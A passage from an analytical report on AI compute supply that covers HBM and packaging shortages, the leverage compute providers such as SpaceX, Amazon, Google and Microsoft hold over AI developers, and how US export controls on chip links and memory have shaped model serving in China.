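Buyers also differ in how early they get machines. Nomura thinks 55% to 60% of NVIDIA's racks in 2027, or more than 40,000, could go to SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, and to neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips. SpaceX alone plans to expand from about 3 gigawatts of computing at the end of 2026 to more than 13 a year later. A developer without its own allocation may be able to rent from these companies, but it can't count on getting the newest racks first.

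### Shortages that affect every chip maker

The midplane problem affects only NVIDIA, but many of the parts inside the rack come from suppliers that its competitors also use. Nomura blamed the later Rubin deliveries on poor yields of HBM4 (the newest type of HBM), limited packaging capacity at TSMC, and the difficulty of cooling denser systems. Patel and colleagues say TSMC's newest factory lines also limit the output of AI chips across the industry, since all the leading designs are moving to them.

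Very few companies make HBM4. Chu and colleagues considered Micron, one of the three main makers, effectively out of the running for Rubin, which left SK Hynix and Samsung. AMD's Helios also needs HBM4. Ironwood and Trainium 3 use the previous type, so poor HBM4 yields hurt them less directly, although the same companies make both types and have to divide their factory capacity between the two.

Ordinary memory has also become scarce and expensive. A Rubin rack has 37 to 55 TB of it attached to its 36 general-purpose processors, more than the rack has in HBM. Chu and colleagues describe a sharp rise in the price of ordinary memory, while long-term contracts have kept the price of HBM steadier. NVIDIA had designed a cheaper prompt-reading chip that used graphics memory instead of HBM, but the chip lost much of its cost advantage as memory prices converged, and NVIDIA began to consider HBM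 versions.

Rising costs are reducing NVIDIA's margins. The company expects a gross margin of 71% to 72% in the current quarter, down from about 75%, and Shilov reports that higher costs have led it to revise its pricing for the next financial year. NVIDIA's supply commitments have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer. Commitments of that size help NVIDIA secure scarce parts and can leave fewer for competitors.

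A shortage of HBM reduces the number of racks manufacturers can build, so developers can serve fewer users or have to charge more, whatever the size of the model. A delay to Kyber instead spreads the same amount of HBM across more, smaller racks. One Kyber rack with the original chip would have used as much HBM as five Rubin racks. If memory remains scarce, finishing Kyber's midplane would therefore let NVIDIA build larger domains but not more total capacity.

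NVIDIA can get around part of the shortage with its Groq chips. They contain no HBM, and Samsung makes them on an older process, so each one adds to the total supply. But they are better suited to producing answers quickly than to running very large models.

### Who can switch to other chips

Google has the most freedom, because it designs its own chips and already runs the largest domains. The smaller Ironwood pod takes 28 milliseconds to read its memory, so Nesov's formula allows only one pod per pipeline and a model of at most 53 trillion parameters. The full pod has a ceiling of about 1,900 trillion, far more than four Kyber racks would have given NVIDIA's customers in 2028. That figure is optimistic because the formula ignores delays in sending data across so large a grid, but even a small fraction of it would cover any model that Nesov expects before 2029.

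Even Google does not have enough chips of its own. In June 2026 it agreed to rent about 110,000 NVIDIA chips from SpaceX until June 2029, according to EconoTimes. They would fill about 1,500 racks. The deal eases a general shortage of computing power, not a shortage of large domains.

Anthropic can use Google's and Amazon's chips as well as NVIDIA's, so a late Kyber rack would not necessarily delay its largest models. Amazon's Trainium 3 helps less than Google's chips because a Trainium 3 domain has the same amount of memory as a Rubin rack.

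OpenAI and xAI depend much more on NVIDIA. OpenAI has also agreed to buy AMD chips, and a Helios rack has about 50% more HBM than a Rubin rack. That would help with a model slightly too large for Rubin, but the gain is far smaller than the one expected from Kyber. SemiAnalysis said the delay gave AMD's later MI500X and Google's TPU v8i a chance to overtake Rubin Ultra in domain size. The MI500X could help OpenAI directly if it arrives on time, but it also depends on a new design and scarce parts.

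Switching chips takes work even when the alternatives are available. Engineers have to rewrite the code that makes a model run fast, and the Kimi K3 benchmarks showed how badly a good chip can perform without that work. Anthropic already runs its models on several kinds of chip, so it has done much of this work. A company that has built everything around NVIDIA's software would probably need months to switch. A model designed for a domain of thousands of chips might be slow on anything else.

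A delay at NVIDIA would therefore mostly change which company can serve the largest models first, rather than postpone them everywhere, because Google has the hardware now and Anthropic can rent it. The advantage may be small. Google had rack-sized domains before NVIDIA sold any, yet OpenAI built ChatGPT into one of the world's most visited websites while relying mainly on eight-chip servers.

A shortage of HBM or of TSMC's capacity could slow every company, and switching to another chip maker would help much less. Companies with the largest advance orders would still receive parts first. A developer without such orders that wanted a domain much larger than a Rubin rack in 2027 would probably have to rent it from Google, which sells a competing model.

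## Who holds the power between AI companies and compute providers

A developer without enough chips of its own has to rent them, often from a company that sells a competing model. The provider could in theory delay a release by refusing to supply more chips, taking back those it has already rented out, or raising the price. Its actual power depends on what the contracts allow and how much each side would lose if the deal ended.

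The best evidence comes from Anthropic's October 2026 filing to go public, in which the company had to describe its suppliers and the risks of depending on them.

### What Anthropic has agreed to buy

Anthropic has committed about $895 billion to future computing and infrastructure, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter's analysis of the updated filing. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that at least $390 billion of the commitments in the original filing go to Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, SpaceX and Microsoft, and that Anthropic owes much of the money no matter how little it uses the chips.

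Long contracts like these protect both sides. The provider has a guaranteed customer, and Anthropic has a claim to capacity that the provider can't simply give to another customer. A provider therefore has the most power before it signs a contract and when the contract is about to end.

About $214 billion of the total is less certain. Some of those contracts allow termination, and others take effect only if the supplier obtains financing, buildings or regulatory approval. For example, $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to the cloud company Lambda lapses if Lambda does not secure a lease on its facility. Anthropic warns that such capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". The risk is that a supplier may be unable to build the capacity, not that it will refuse to serve a model.

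Anthropic warns investors of a different risk, that Amazon, Google and Microsoft might slow it down for commercial reasons. The three companies need chips for their own AI products and could "prioritize their own compute needs", according to passages quoted in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). They could also learn about Anthropic's business from its use of their machines. None of the risks that Forlini and Cape Fear Advisors describe involves a supplier reviewing a model before its release.

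### Suppliers that are also investors

Amazon has strong reasons not to delay Anthropic's releases. In April 2026 it valued its stake in Anthropic at about $74 billion, and Anthropic had promised to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's chips and cloud services over ten years, according to Fortune (2026). At that valuation, if a delayed release reduced Anthropic's value by a tenth, Amazon would lose roughly $7 billion on paper, plus any sales of the new model through its own cloud.

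Amazon's stake in Anthropic gives it little say over releases. The stake consists of convertible notes and non-voting preferred stock. After the public offering, Anthropic's "strategic business partners" mainly hold a non-voting class of shares, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust elects most of the board, and the founders' company has 50.1% of the votes on most other matters.

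Suppliers also help to finance Anthropic's hardware. According to Epoch AI, lenders have provided about $15.2 billion for data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity, and Google has promised conditional support if the operator, Fluidstack, stops paying rent. Google can influence which sites get built, but it also has a reason to keep Anthropic in business. If Anthropic stopped paying Fluidstack, Google could have to cover some of what Fluidstack owes.

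Anthropic has spent years on software that assigns work to chips from Amazon, Google, NVIDIA and AMD across several clouds. It also had plenty of money to pay for alternatives. At the end of June, only two non-bank companies had larger cash reserves, according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026).

Anthropic has also begun a programme called Anthropic Direct, under which it leases chips in dedicated data centres. It expects to pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years, and its partners will provide the land and power and run the buildings. Anthropic will still depend on these partners, but it can choose ones that don't sell a rival model.

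A complete list of an AI company's suppliers is hard to compile. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, only four of which both sides named. Anthropic's $11.6 billion commitment to Akamai appeared only in Akamai's filings. A provider that withdrew its chips might not know how much capacity Anthropic had elsewhere.

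### Renting from a competitor

In spring 2026 Anthropic had far more demand than it had planned for, and its usage limits frustrated customers, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026). SpaceX, which had bought Elon Musk's AI company xAI, had spare chips. xAI had built its Colossus 1 data centre in 2024 to train its Grok model. An analyst quoted in Roytburg's *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago* (2026) estimated that Grok earned less than $1 billion a year, too little to keep the site busy.

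SpaceX also struggled with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). The mix of chips was less of a problem for Anthropic because inference doesn't need the tight synchronisation that training does, as Tom's Hardware points out.

The two companies announced the deal on 6 May and expanded it twice within six months. The terms in the table come from *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

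| Date in 2026 | Capacity | Monthly payment | When either side can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 May, announcement | All of Colossus 1: over 220,000 NVIDIA GPUs | Not announced | Not announced |
| 12 June, SpaceX's prospectus | About 325,000 GPUs at two sites | $1.25 billion | On 90 days' notice, after the first three months |
| 26 October, Anthropic's filing | Full delivery expected in December | About $3.1 billion at full delivery | On 90 days' notice, from January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |

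The June terms work out to about $5.30 per GPU per hour, more than two and a half times the $2 that Pope assumes. At that rent, the full GB200 rack in the earlier example would produce a million tokens for about 25 cents instead of 9. Real costs would be several times higher, but Anthropic charges $50 for a million output tokens from Fable. A developer with a popular model can therefore release it even at a very high rent.

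The shortage has still been expensive for Anthropic. In the third quarter it received $5.0 billion of short-term computing, which it said cost significantly more than computing under its longer contracts. It cited this as one of two main reasons for its $567 million operating loss that quarter.

### What refusal would have cost in May

Of the companies involved, only SpaceX could have refused the deal. Amazon and Google evidently had no exclusive right to supply Anthropic, since Anthropic was able to sign with SpaceX.

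If SpaceX had refused to rent to Anthropic, it would have given up $1.25 billion a month under the June terms, unless it found another tenant. SpaceX was also about to sell shares to the public, and the deal gave it a major AI customer to show investors. Without the deal, Anthropic would have had to keep its usage limits, shift chips away from research or look for another supplier. It released Fable a month after the deal was announced, so the new capacity may have helped with the launch. But Anthropic planned from the start to ration Fable, which suggests that without SpaceX it would have set tighter limits or launched a few weeks later rather than abandon the release.

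Before agreeing to the lease, Musk carried out a kind of review of Anthropic, which he had called "evil" three months earlier. In posts quoted by Willison, he said he had since spent a lot of time with its senior staff to learn how they made Claude good for humanity, and was then comfortable with the lease. He judged the company as a whole rather than testing a particular model, and he had strong financial reasons to be satisfied.

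Musk added that SpaceX reserved the "right to reclaim the compute" if Anthropic's AI took actions that harmed humanity. The press release did not mention this condition, and nobody has confirmed that it is in the contract, according to Euronews (2026). Willison assumed that Musk would decide what counted as harm, and called the condition a new supply risk for Anthropic.

### What a break would cost now

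SpaceX and Anthropic both have more to lose than they did in May. An unnamed customer, identified by Bloomberg as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, or about $5.03 billion. Anthropic spent almost the same amount, $5.0 billion, on short-term computing that quarter, although neither company has said that the two figures cover the same chips. If they do, SpaceX accounted for about half of the $9.9 billion Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the quarter. SpaceX probably supplied a smaller share of the chips Anthropic used, because its chips cost more.

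By late November SpaceX was earning more than half its revenue by renting computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026). In June it had told the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it could easily find other customers for the chips Anthropic was renting, because of the shortage. That was more plausible at a rent of $1.25 billion a month than at $3.1 billion, which very few companies could afford. Each month the chips stood idle would cost SpaceX $3.1 billion in lost rent.

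The investor Chamath Palihapitiya thinks SpaceX has more bargaining power than Anthropic. On a podcast in November, he argued that if new data centres became scarce, SpaceX could cancel the companies' agreements and offer the same chips at two or three times the price, and Anthropic would have little choice but to accept. IT之家's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers his argument and Musk's reply that the cancellation clause could also hurt SpaceX, which would earn less if computing became plentiful and cheap.

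Doubling the current price would bring it to $6.2 billion a month, more than Anthropic's average monthly revenue of $5.7 billion in the third quarter. Anthropic could not pay that for long unless its revenue grew substantially, so SpaceX would probably have to accept a smaller increase or rent out fewer chips. SpaceX could still seriously harm Anthropic, because the earliest exit dates fall in April and May 2027, while almost all of the $214 billion of less certain capacity is due after September.

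Anthropic may be the first to leave its agreements with SpaceX. It has said it wants to replace short-term computing capacity with cheaper long-term capacity, and Cape Fear Advisors expects it to drop the SpaceX agreements before any others. When reports suggested that this could happen after mid-2027, Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the chips back but that he expected the opposite, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026).

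The 90-day notice period also makes the exit clause a poor way to stop a particular model. It is longer than the two months that Anthropic restricted Mythos, and it would give the company time to move its service. By contrast, the US government took Fable offline in June, three days after its launch, by ordering Anthropic directly.

### Who decides what to cut

If a compute provider takes back chips, the AI company still decides which work to cut back. Anthropic, for example, could delay a new model, limit an old one or do less research.

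Anthropic spends most of its computing budget on research and development. In the first half of 2026 it spent $9.7 billion on computing for that work and $2.4 billion on serving customers, according to Kahn. The $9.7 billion looks high beside the $5.6 billion that Forlini gives for all computing in the second quarter, and it may include the cost of serving. If it does, serving customers still accounted for only a quarter of the total.

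On those figures, Anthropic could lose a third of its computing power and still serve every customer by cutting research by less than half. This estimate is rough, because some chips suit one kind of work better than another and the service has grown since June. It still suggests that losing a provider would be more likely to delay models Anthropic has yet to train than a model it is ready to release.

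Starting a new service takes even less hardware. In the earlier example, five GB200 racks could serve a 10-trillion-parameter model to a million users having short conversations. A provider would have to take away almost all of a large developer's chips to prevent a launch on that scale.

### OpenAI's exclusive supplier

Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier until January 2025, and even the extra capacity OpenAI got from Oracle in 2024 came through an arrangement that included Microsoft. A provider in that position could have delayed a release simply by building data centres too slowly. Altman's complaints in 2025 show that OpenAI had too few chips, but they don't show that Microsoft held any back to influence a release.

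Microsoft and OpenAI loosened their exclusive cloud arrangement in stages. In January 2025, Microsoft exchanged its exclusive rights for a right of first refusal on new capacity. It gave up that right in October 2025, when OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services and Microsoft kept a stake of about 27% in OpenAI. OpenAI also made a deal with Oracle, reportedly worth $300 billion, and one with Amazon worth $38 billion.

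The October agreement preserved one exclusive right for Microsoft by still requiring OpenAI to sell its API through Microsoft's Azure cloud. This gave Microsoft control over an important sales channel but not a general veto over releases, because OpenAI could still offer a new model in ChatGPT.

An AI developer can still depend on a compute provider after their exclusive arrangement ends. New data centres take years to get running after contracts are signed, and a developer in OpenAI's position would find it hard to replace its main provider in 90 days. Microsoft would also have lost heavily if the two companies had split, both as a shareholder and because its own products relied on OpenAI's models.

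### Customers that lost their cloud service

Cloud companies have cut off customers in other industries, sometimes with little notice. In January 2021, days after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon suspended the social network Parler with about a day's notice. Amazon said it had reported 98 posts that encouraged violence and that Parler had failed to moderate such content effectively. Parler sued, arguing that the contract entitled it to 30 days' notice, but a federal judge refused to order Amazon to restore the service. Parler was offline for about five weeks before it returned with another host.

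Microsoft took a narrower step in September 2025, when it disabled some of the cloud storage and AI services used by Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit. The Guardian and two partner publications had reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, and Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company reviewed its own business records without opening the customer's files and found evidence that supported parts of the report. It continued its other work for the Israeli government. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data and planned to use Amazon's cloud.

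In both cases the provider could cite a rule in its contract and evidence that others had made public. Neither customer paid enough for its loss to threaten the provider's business. Both customers could also look for another host, so the provider could end its own involvement but could not stop the activity.

Those conditions would rarely hold for an unreleased AI model. The model hasn't harmed anybody outside the company, and the test results that might justify stopping it belong to the developer. A standard acceptable-use policy forbids customers from using a cloud service to cause harm, but a developer doesn't clearly break that rule by selling a general-purpose model that others might misuse. A provider could write stricter terms into a new contract, such as outside testing before each release, but developers would have good reason to choose another provider without those terms.

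### A provider acting alone

No compute provider is publicly known to have delayed a frontier model for safety reasons. Even when the government shut down Fable in June, Amazon apparently only reported a jailbreak.

OpenAI and Microsoft, its compute provider, once had a joint board that reviewed the safety of new models before deployment. In late 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 with some Bing users in India before the board had reviewed it, as the company acknowledged to the New York Times in 2024. Microsoft wanted the model for its own search engine, and a provider that sells its customer's models will often have the same incentive to skip a review.

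A provider that blocked a release without being legally required to would lose rental income and possibly the customer. If it withheld capacity it had agreed to supply, it could also be sued for breach of contract. The developer could still launch the model on other companies' chips. Providers could prevent that only by acting together, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to boycott a customer. A law requiring all providers to enforce the same decision would remove most of these obstacles.

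Without such a law, providers have considerable power over how many chips a developer gets and what it pays for them. They have the most power during a shortage, when the developer can't easily replace the chips and the provider can find another customer. A provider can slow a developer's research and force it to ration a new model, but the developer still decides whether to release the model.

If a developer built a model too large for ordinary racks that ran well only on Google's pods of thousands of chips, Google could delay the model's release by declining to rent out the pods or by using them for Gemini first. Anthropic is less likely to end up in that position because it has software for moving work between chips, but it has to design its models to run well on more than one kind of machine.

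## What export controls on memory and links have done

A government can act earlier than a compute provider, by deciding which chips reach a country. The United States has restricted chip exports to China since October 2022. Its officials mainly targeted military computing and the training of large models, but several of their rules also restricted the links and memory that serving depends on.

### The limit on links, 2022 to 2023

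*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), required a licence to sell China any chip that met two thresholds. The chip had to transfer at least a combined 600 GB per second to and from other chips, excluding memory traffic, and score at least 4,800 on the measure of arithmetic performance that BIS now calls total processing performance. BIS would normally refuse the licence.

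NVIDIA's A100 barely met both limits, with links of exactly 600 GB per second and a score of 4,992. The controls covered only chips that reached both, so NVIDIA could avoid them by slowing the links alone. It sold China the A800 and later the H800, which had links of 400 GB per second and the same arithmetic speed and memory as the A100 and H100.

The table gives NVIDIA's specifications for the chips that the successive rules banned or allowed.

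| Chip | Arithmetic score | Links, both directions (GB per second) | HBM (GB) | Memory bandwidth (TB per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 80 | 2.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 80 | 2.0 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 80 | 3.35 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 80 | 3.35 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 96 | 4.0 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 141 | 4.8 |

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s and had to work around their limited links. Among other measures, it set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units to handle communication. This left about 15% less capacity for arithmetic, an inconvenience that did not stop DeepSeek from building a leading model.

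The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the limit on links in 2023. Its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) attributes the change to public comments, recent technology and a review of how the old rule had affected national security. The text of the new rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), says more directly that chips below the old limits were "still useful for training advanced AI".

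From then on, an arithmetic score of 4,800 was enough to restrict a data-centre chip, which ruled out the A800 and H800. A score of 1,600 was also enough if the chip's density, its score per square millimetre, was at least 5.92. An official quoted by Export Compliance Daily said the density test was meant to stop companies from combining small chips to match a large one. Exporters could still sell chips below these limits, but had to notify BIS first if a chip scored at least 2,400, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

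NVIDIA's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 and had a density of about 2.9, so it also fell just outside the notification band. The rules didn't limit links or memory, so NVIDIA gave the H20 the full 900 GB per second of link bandwidth and more memory than the H100.

### Why links and arithmetic matter differently for serving

The H20 has about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic throughput, so it is a poor chip for training, but it is good for decode, which spends most of its time reading memory. Eight H20s can read DeepSeek-V3's 671 GB of weights in 21 milliseconds, compared with 25 for eight H100s. They can also hold the whole model in memory, which eight H100s cannot.

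An H20's arithmetic speed limits how many users it can serve. DeepSeek-V3 takes about 74 billion operations per token, so an H20 running at its full 8-bit speed could produce at most 4,000 tokens per second. This limit need not matter much during decode, since the H100s in LMSYS's test produced only about 2,800 tokens per second each. It matters more for prompts, which each H100 in the same test read at about 6,500 tokens per second, faster than any H20 could.

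The H20's weaker arithmetic is an advantage for a small service, because the service needs fewer simultaneous conversations to keep the chips busy. By Pope's rule for batch size, DeepSeek-V3 running at 8 bits needs a batch of about 5,300 conversations on H100s and about 670 on H20s.

A limit on links affects an MoE model in every layer, because each token's data must travel to its experts and back. The slowdown depends on both the speed of each link and the number of chips the fast links join, but the 2022 rule covered only the speed. By Zhao and colleagues' method, a 72-chip rack with links as slow as the H800's would need 3.7 milliseconds per token for DeepSeek-V3's exchanges, instead of 0.82. Since 3.7 milliseconds is a tenth of the time Nesov allows for a pass, a maker could have met the limit on links and still offered a large domain of linked chips that served big models quickly.

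NVIDIA sold the H800 in eight-chip servers, and DeepSeek spread V3's experts over dozens of these servers. Most of the traffic therefore crossed the InfiniBand links between servers, which the export rule had not slowed. The slower links inside each server probably made little difference to serving the model this way.

To limit the size of model that China could serve quickly, the rule would have had to cap the number of chips in a domain or the domain's total memory and bandwidth, which no rule has done so far.

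### Memory becomes a target

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* extended export controls to memory in December 2024. It required licences for HBM that moves more than 2 GB per second for each square millimetre of the stack, a threshold that all HBM then in production exceeded. The rule covered only memory sold separately, not HBM already packaged with a processor, so NVIDIA could keep selling the H20 while Chinese chip makers lost their legal supply of the same kind of memory.

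In April 2025, NVIDIA disclosed that it now needed a licence to sell China the H20, or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, link bandwidth or a combination of the two. This requirement was the closest American policy has come to targeting model serving. About three months later, the US government agreed to grant licences, and Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20.

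The January 2026 rule went much further in the other direction by making the H200 eligible for export to China. BIS now reviews applications case by case for chips with an arithmetic score below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. Exporters must declare a chip's link bandwidth and HBM capacity, and an independent American laboratory must check both figures, but the rule sets no limit on either. The combined arithmetic score of all units of a chip exported to China can't exceed half that of the units its maker has sold for use in the United States.

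AMD's MI325X, which the rule names as an example, has 256 GB of memory. Eight of them hold about 2 TB, enough for the weights of a 4-trillion-parameter model at 4 bits each. An eight-chip H200 server holds just over half as much. So although the rule leaves out newer chips such as the B200, whose memory is too fast, it does not limit Chinese companies to small models.

### Why few H200s reached the mainland

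American approval was not enough to get Nvidia's H200 chips into China. Li (2026), in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*, reports that more Chinese buyers had US licences by July 2026 but deliveries were still negligible. The first chips arrived in August, after China began issuing its own import licences. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the US allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside mainland China.

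Washington seems to have been the more eager side. BIS head Jeffrey Kessler pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

In November NVIDIA said it had stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China, where it had sold $2.4 billion of them and related products in the previous quarter. Its interim chief executive gave no reason and didn't say whether sales would resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, adds that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

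American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so they were probably not what kept those chips out of the mainland. Together the chips have as much memory as about 6,300 GB200 racks. The 10,000 that each of the large companies received are alone over five times as many as DeepSeek used for its whole service in early 2025.

Georgetown University researcher Jacob Feldgoise thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from NVIDIA, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). If so, China itself chose the largest restriction on its serving hardware in late 2026.

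### Chinese models and the servers they fit

Nesov observes that Chinese developers aim for about a trillion parameters, which suggests that the eight-chip server shaped their designs. The table compares four leading models with the servers that China could legally buy at some point. The last three rows assume that the developer or host stores all the weights at 4 bits.

| Model | Total parameters | Size of weights (TB) | Smallest domain that holds the weights |
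|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 0.67 | H20 server (0.77 TB) |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 0.5 | H800 server (0.64 TB) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 0.8 | H200 server (1.1 TB) |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1.4 | None; two H200 servers |

V3's weights are slightly too big to fit on one of the H800 servers DeepSeek used, but DeepSeek spread the model over many servers anyway. Fitting a model on one server is most useful to other companies that download the weights and want a simple way to run them.

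By 2026 the largest models were too big for most of these servers. Moonshot still released Kimi K3, which needs two H200 servers, in the same month that Li described H200 deliveries as negligible.

V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters, about a ninth of Nesov's latest guess for Anthropic's Opus 4 series. This low number is harder to explain by server size, since activating more parameters takes up no extra memory. Nesov attributes it to a shortage of computing power, arguing that a developer with more would get a better model of the same total size by activating more parameters for each token.

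Mistral's Large 4 has the same number of active parameters as V4-Pro and fewer in total, even though Mistral, a French company, could use NVIDIA's rack-generation chips. Money can limit a model's size as much as export controls can. Chinese developers might have built somewhat larger models without the controls, but the sizes alone don't prove it.

### Huawei's 384-chip domain

Huawei couldn't match NVIDIA's chips one for one, so it used more chips. Its CloudMatrix 384 connects 384 Ascend 910C chips, each with 128 GB of HBM, through fast links that run across many racks. Together they have 49 TB of memory and can read it at about 1,230 TB per second. That is almost four times the memory of an NVIDIA GB200 rack and twice the bandwidth, although SemiAnalysis estimated that the system draws about four times the power.

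*Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* reports tests with DeepSeek-R1 at 8 bits. The engineers used 160 of the 910C chips for decode. Each chip contains two processors, so they had 320 processors and placed one expert on each. Other groups of 16 chips processed the prompts.

| Task | Time allowed per output token | Tokens per second per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Reading prompts | – | 6,688 |
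| Writing answers | 50 milliseconds | 1,943 |
| Writing answers | 15 milliseconds | 538 |

At the slower setting, users get about 20 tokens per second, the same speed DeepSeek offered in early 2025, and each chip produces about as much output as one of DeepSeek's H800s did. Raising the speed to 67 tokens per second cuts each chip's output by almost three quarters. These are Huawei's own results for a system it sells, using software it tuned for this model, so an ordinary customer may get worse performance.

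The domain is large enough for much bigger models than DeepSeek-R1. It can read 46 TB in the 37.5 milliseconds that Nesov allows for a pass. If half of that is weights, the model can have about 23 trillion parameters at 8 bits, or 46 trillion at 4 bits, compared with 27 trillion for a pair of GB200 racks. A Chinese developer with access to one of these systems is therefore not limited by domain size, though it may still struggle to get enough of them.

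HBM is the main reason. Each 910C uses eight stacks of an older type, so one CloudMatrix needs 3,072 stacks, over five times as many as a GB200 rack. SemiAnalysis reported in September 2025 that memory had become the bottleneck in Huawei's production. That month, Huawei announced that it would use its own HBM in its next chips and planned to link 8,192 of those chips in a system called the Atlas 950 SuperPoD in late 2026.

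The December 2024 rule affects serving in China in a way the old limit on links did not. Huawei can make up for slow chips and slow links by using more of both, but every extra chip needs more HBM. The HBM shortage limits how many users Huawei's systems can serve and probably raises the price, but it does little to limit the size of the model any one system can run.

### Smuggling, renting and foreign hosts

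Controls on sales to China also miss chips that Chinese companies obtain or use elsewhere. NVIDIA can't legally sell Grace Blackwell chips, the generation in the GB200 rack, to China. Technopolis News reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on them, but it doesn't describe the signs. Dan Fisher-Owens, a lawyer who works on export rules, told the outlet that the training may have happened in data centres outside China.

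Smugglers can supply a service more easily than a large training run, because a service needs far fewer chips. But a liquid-cooled rack weighs more than a tonne and needs regular maintenance, so smuggling probably favours eight-chip servers. Smuggling would therefore add capacity in China but few large domains.

A company can also get the large domains by renting abroad, which the rules largely allowed until November 2026. The size of this rental business is uncertain, but the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new remote-access rule could cut NVIDIA's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News. Even the lower figure is more than four times what NVIDIA would take in over a year from H200 sales to China at the pace of its last quarter. The forecast covers lost sales to everyone the rule affects, but it suggests that Chinese demand had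 moved abroad on a large scale.

The November rule requires a licence for data centres that serve Chinese companies. It also requires licences to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because BIS thinks chips sold there may end up with Chinese users. Morrison Foerster notes that American-owned operators in those countries are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. The rule also covers operators that bought their chips for another purpose and later began renting them to Chinese customers.

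The threshold for data centres limits arithmetic performance but not memory, as most earlier limits did. It is equivalent to about 300 GB200 chips with 56 TB of HBM, or about 760 H200s with 107 TB. A Chinese company that stayed just below the threshold could therefore get almost twice as much memory, and about 1.5 times the memory bandwidth for decode, by renting the older H200s, although its groups of directly linked chips would be smaller.

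None of these rules stops a foreign company from serving a Chinese model to its own customers. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their weights, so an American host can download V4-Pro or Kimi K3 and run it on GB300 racks that neither developer could buy. SemiAnalysis benchmarked both models on such racks. The November rule restricts computing that a data centre provides to or for Chinese companies, and it doesn't appear to cover a host that sells tokens to American customers on its own account.

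Hardware in the developer's own country has almost no influence on whether the public can use an open-weight model, because anyone with suitable chips can host it once the weights are public. The developer earns less when other companies host the model, and it may have to charge more or set tighter limits on its own service.

### Chips that link only to a fixed set

A chipmaker could build the limit into the hardware. Sastry and colleagues discuss physical limits on networking as a way to stop chips from being used in very large training runs. In one version, known as a fixed set, each chip would be built to open fast links only to a preset list of other chips. A government could then allow exports of powerful chips in sets of eight but not 72.

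This would cap the size of a domain directly, which the 2022 rule did not. Eight GB300 chips have about 2.2 TB of memory. By Nesov's formula, they could serve a model of about 2 trillion parameters at 80 tokens per second, compared with 20 trillion for the full rack.

Pipelining would weaken the cap. At 40 tokens per second, three sets in a row could serve almost 7 trillion parameters. The maker would also have to restrict the ordinary network connections between sets, and even that would slow pipelining far less than spreading experts across sets. If each chip could send only 1 GB per second outside its set, a fiftieth of what InfiniBand provides, spreading DeepSeek-V3's experts over many sets would take more than 700 milliseconds per token, which is too slow to be useful. A pipeline would still work, because sending a batch of 1,000 tokens from one set of eight chips to the next would take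 less than two milliseconds.

Slow links between chips hinder training more than inference, because in training the chips must exchange corrections for all of the model's parameters as well as the data for each token. A fixed limit on link speed is therefore more effective against large training runs, its original target, than against the release of a model that is already trained.

The usual objection is that such limits also affect ordinary customers. A hospital or a bank might want a large domain to run a harmless model quickly, and the chip cannot distinguish that model from a dangerous one of the same size. SemiAnalysis' comparison of B200 servers with the GB200 rack suggests that customers limited to sets of eight chips would pay almost nothing extra to run DeepSeek-R1 at 25 tokens per second, but about twice as much at 100. The extra cost would fall mainly on fast services such as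 coding assistants.

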